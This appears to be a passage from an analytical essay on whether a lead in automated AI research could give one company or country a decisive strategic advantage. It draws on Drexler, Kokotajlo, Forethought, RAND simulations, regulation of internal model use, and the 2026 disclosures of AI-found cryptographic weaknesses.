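AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for releasing models promptly, because a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and react to AI. Release also gives more people access to frontier abilities and lets outside researchers study them. But attackers gain access too, which is why Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. Limited access can spread some benefits without a full release, though the developer still decides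 who gets them.

The law gives outsiders only a partial view. Kwon and Casper compare the rules as of January 2026.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Apparently covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Covered explicitly | Covered explicitly |
| Regular reporting | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for models on the market | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
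| Serious incidents | Must be reported throughout a model's life | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Main gaps | Developers judge which changes matter enough for a new assessment | "Extensive" internal use has no definition, and nobody independently checks the summaries | The same, and no protection for whistleblowers |

The EU also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but a company could try to claim it for an automated AI researcher. In the United States, a proposed federal law could not be enforced against systems used only inside the company.

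Quarterly summaries are slow for this purpose. Anthropic's major releases have come less than three months apart on average, so its staff could start and finish working with a new model between two summaries. The summaries also don't have to include the underlying test results. The most detailed evidence so far on how much AI speeds up research has come from voluntary disclosures and from METR's assessment, much of which Anthropic redacted. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

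Regulators would also find it hard to check what companies report. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

### Which arrangement Drexler assumed

Drexler mostly pictured automated AI research being sold on a market. He pointed to cloud companies that already sold "AI as a service", and he expected the capacity for AI research to be widely distributed. But his argument doesn't depend on this. He wrote that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that the research tasks would be much the same either way.

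Anyone with the money can now buy Fable 5.2, but the leading AI companies keep their best training techniques to themselves and give their own staff first use of each new model. The ten-week head start for Anthropic's staff is short enough that customers still get most of the benefit. If a leading company extended that to a year, its tools would be closed to outsiders as well as its methods, without any change in the technology.

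## Whether a lead in automated research becomes a decisive advantage

A company that kept its best automated researchers to itself for a year would be ahead, but whether it could dominate others would depend on what they could do by then. Drexler distinguishes supercapabilities, which are abilities that are enormous by present standards, from what Bostrom calls superpowers. A superpower is an ability in some critical area, such as hacking, persuasion or economic production, that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. Only one actor at a time can have a given superpower, so if three companies could each find almost every flaw in the world's software within a week, they would all have a supercapability but not a superpower.

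Drexler thinks superintelligence would reliably bring supercapabilities, but that superpowers would depend on circumstances that people can partly choose. He finds it hard to imagine a single system with more AI capability than the world outside it. However, he writes that fast-improving proprietary tools could open wide gaps and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader, so distributed progress is possible in his model but not guaranteed.

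### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a follower improves along the same curve as the leader, always six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower at the start and still twice as capable ten years later.

Now suppose that capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date of the leader's vertical asymptote. The follower's asymptote comes six months later. When the leader has d months left, it is ahead by a factor of

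(d + 6) / d.

Copying reduces this factor. If the follower can reproduce each of the leader's advances two months later, it is never more than two months behind, and the factor is (d + 2)/d.

| Months until the leader's asymptote | Leader's advantage without copying | With copying after two months | With copying that speeds up as research does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 times | 1.08 times | 1.08 times |
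| 12 | 1.5 times | 1.17 times | 1.08 times |
| 6 | 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.08 times |
| 3 | 3 times | 1.67 times | 1.08 times |
| 1 | 7 times | 3 times | 1.08 times |

In the last column, copying takes two months at first, and the delay shrinks in proportion to the time left. This is the only case in which the leader stops pulling away.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that automated research makes any lead grow ever faster until nobody can close it. The table supports this only if growth is faster than exponential and copying can't keep up. The lead would also stop growing once rounds of improvement couldn't get any shorter. If both developers ended up growing 16-fold a year, as in the earlier example with a three-month minimum, a six-month lead would settle at fourfold.

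In practice, a follower picks up some methods quickly and others slowly. Suppose the leader's research doubles its capability every six months, the follower's own research takes twelve, and copying closes 10 percent of the gap each month. If the gap is measured in doublings, it settles at

(1/6 − 1/12) / 0.1 ≈ 0.83 doublings,

which is a 1.8-fold lead. If AI then makes both companies' research ten times as fast but copying stays as slow as before, the gap settles at 8.3 doublings, or about 320-fold. The follower is five months behind in both cases. A steady lag, such as the four months by which open models trail closed ones, could therefore hide an enormous increase in the leader's advantage.

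Copying also does more to keep a follower close than to help it catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's methods. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario and fitted the model to them, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure a real rivalry.

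### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Ord's remark that faster loops widen gaps applies most clearly to an explosive takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff with many developers. He accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance of such an advantage at 30 percent or more.

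Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He argues that if progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead used to. If it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that length today.

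Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep its lead by hiding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones. It would then know more than any rival without having to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

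In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and one project has 300 that nobody else has, which is a three-year lead. Once research is ten times as fast, those 300 discoveries are a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo had assumed the project would keep its three-year lead during the takeoff, but that would require a tenfold increase, to 3,000, in the number of discoveries nobody else has.

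Whether a leading project can turn its lead into a decisive advantage depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their work secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

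Kokotajlo concluded that a widely distributed takeoff makes a decisive advantage much less likely. He still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get one. Today's leading AI companies are more secretive than developers were in 2019, which makes them more like the two cars, but their competitors have stayed only months behind.

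### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader might also become dominant without using force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy in which AI and robots do the work. Such an economy can use its output to build more workers, so larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones.

Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and another has 40 percent, and each bloc's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output. If the larger bloc's output would go to infinity in 20 years, the smaller bloc's would take 30. The larger bloc's share rises to 67 percent after ten years, 75 percent after 15 and 92 percent after 19. The arithmetic is the same as before, but with a lag of ten years instead of six months.

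A country with less than half of world output could not do this alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter, though Forethought finds it plausible that leading in AI would raise its share above half. The country would also depend on foreign suppliers, especially for chips. If leaving world trade cut its output to a third of the previous level, an economy that doubled every year would need about 19 months to recover. A government might accept that loss to gain lasting dominance.

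Forethought is more convinced by the objection that technology would spread. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could make a lot of money by showing German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Forethought thinks a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is the most likely to make that effort.

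In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that ordinary leaking and spying would not become 100 times faster just because research did. This is a good argument about secrets that pass from person to person, but it is less convincing about products that companies deliberately sell abroad.

A single company would have a much harder time. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, according to Forethought. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that total after nine months. If doubling took a year, as Forethought estimates for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would take almost nine years. That would leave plenty of time for rivals to catch up in AI and for governments to intervene. Forethought later wrote that faster doubling seemed more plausible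 if a software explosion came first.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower over 20 years. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 96 percent of these extreme cases, the lead in technology was self-reinforcing.

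Sytsma drew each uncertain parameter evenly from a wide range, so the shares depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities. In five eighths of the range for technology, a lead reinforces itself. The upper end of that range rests on Sytsma's assumption that a quarter of the leader's research speed-up would survive imitation. Much of the disagreement about decisive advantage is over that fraction, so simulations that assume a value for it can't settle the disagreement.

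In some of Sytsma's runs, the follower began restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Even strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 percent of the cases with a self-reinforcing technology lead, compared with 93 percent of the others. When the follower acted earlier, the 12 percent rose to about 25 percent. The model leaves out alliances and many other political responses, which could make a real follower more successful.

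### Allies, governments and defenders

Several rivals could pool their computing power. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of the world's research chips and three rivals have 20 percent each. With λ at 0.6, each rival does research at about 66 percent of the leader's speed, but together they would be 28 percent faster than the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that such alliances would form easily, because AI progress relied on rare, talented people talking face to face. That obstacle should matter less when AI does most of the research, though the rivals would still have to trust one another with their secrets.

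A follower might steal the leader's model instead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that current security can't stop capable governments from stealing models. A single theft could erase a lead in software almost overnight, so a leader that wants to stay ahead has to protect every new model. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model.

Even without theft, shared progress may let followers catch up eventually. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI leads erode quickly, partly because AI keeps getting cheaper. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that secret innovations could slow followers considerably, but that followers should still catch up in the long run if some progress remains public. A leader may not need that long if it can turn its advantage into control of factories, weapons or a government within a few months.

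Taking control would usually require more than better software. *Against racing to AGI* notes that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that a dominant power might first have to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. An AI far better than today's might do this against today's defences but fail against a country whose AI was only slightly worse than the attacker's.

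Governments would also probably intervene. Drexler thinks any attempt to take over the world would be hard to hide and would provoke powerful actors to stop it early. Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes in his review, found it plausible that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it could take control through lobbying and political campaigns that its AI made far more effective. State intervention is therefore a weaker safeguard if the government depends on the company.

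Drexler mainly proposes strengthening defences before anyone can attack. AI systems would first compete in simulations that favour the attackers, with some systems designing attacks and others designing defences. Defenders would then install the best protections with a wide margin of safety and monitor potentially dangerous physical resources. This preparation could stop even a superintelligent attacker, because the defenders could have far more resources and more time.

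A security system strong enough to stop every possible attacker could itself give whoever controls it a decisive advantage. Drexler wants the system to be impartial, but acknowledges that his sketch leaves the political questions open.

Defenders may also have little time. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that a few days later, OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would initially get its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities. Restricting access can give defenders a head start, but it also widens the gap between those with access and everyone else.

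### Two discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models. They promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

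Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead of the other in this area. One could still have been first by several months, and they didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. A lead of a few months may matter little at today's pace but a great deal later in a takeoff.

Outsiders can learn even less about the two companies' lead over everyone else, because a foreign company or intelligence agency that had made the same discovery would have good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

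Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. If companies publish harmless discoveries and hide dangerous ones, rivals will learn the discoveries that matter most for power more slowly than AI research usually spreads.

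Having two discoverers also made secrecy less valuable. If one company had tried to exploit a weakness that both had found, the other could have ended its advantage by reporting it, a check that a sole discoverer would not have faced. Both companies reported what they had found, and the US government gained early knowledge that other governments may have lacked.

The advantage lasts only while people keep using the vulnerable cryptography. Replacement standards already existed, so defenders only have to install them, which fits Drexler's case for preparing in advance. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

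Installing them is still slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027. If automated research found such weaknesses ten times as often, and replacing the affected software still took half a year, there would be ten times as many weaknesses at any given time that someone had discovered but others had not yet fixed.
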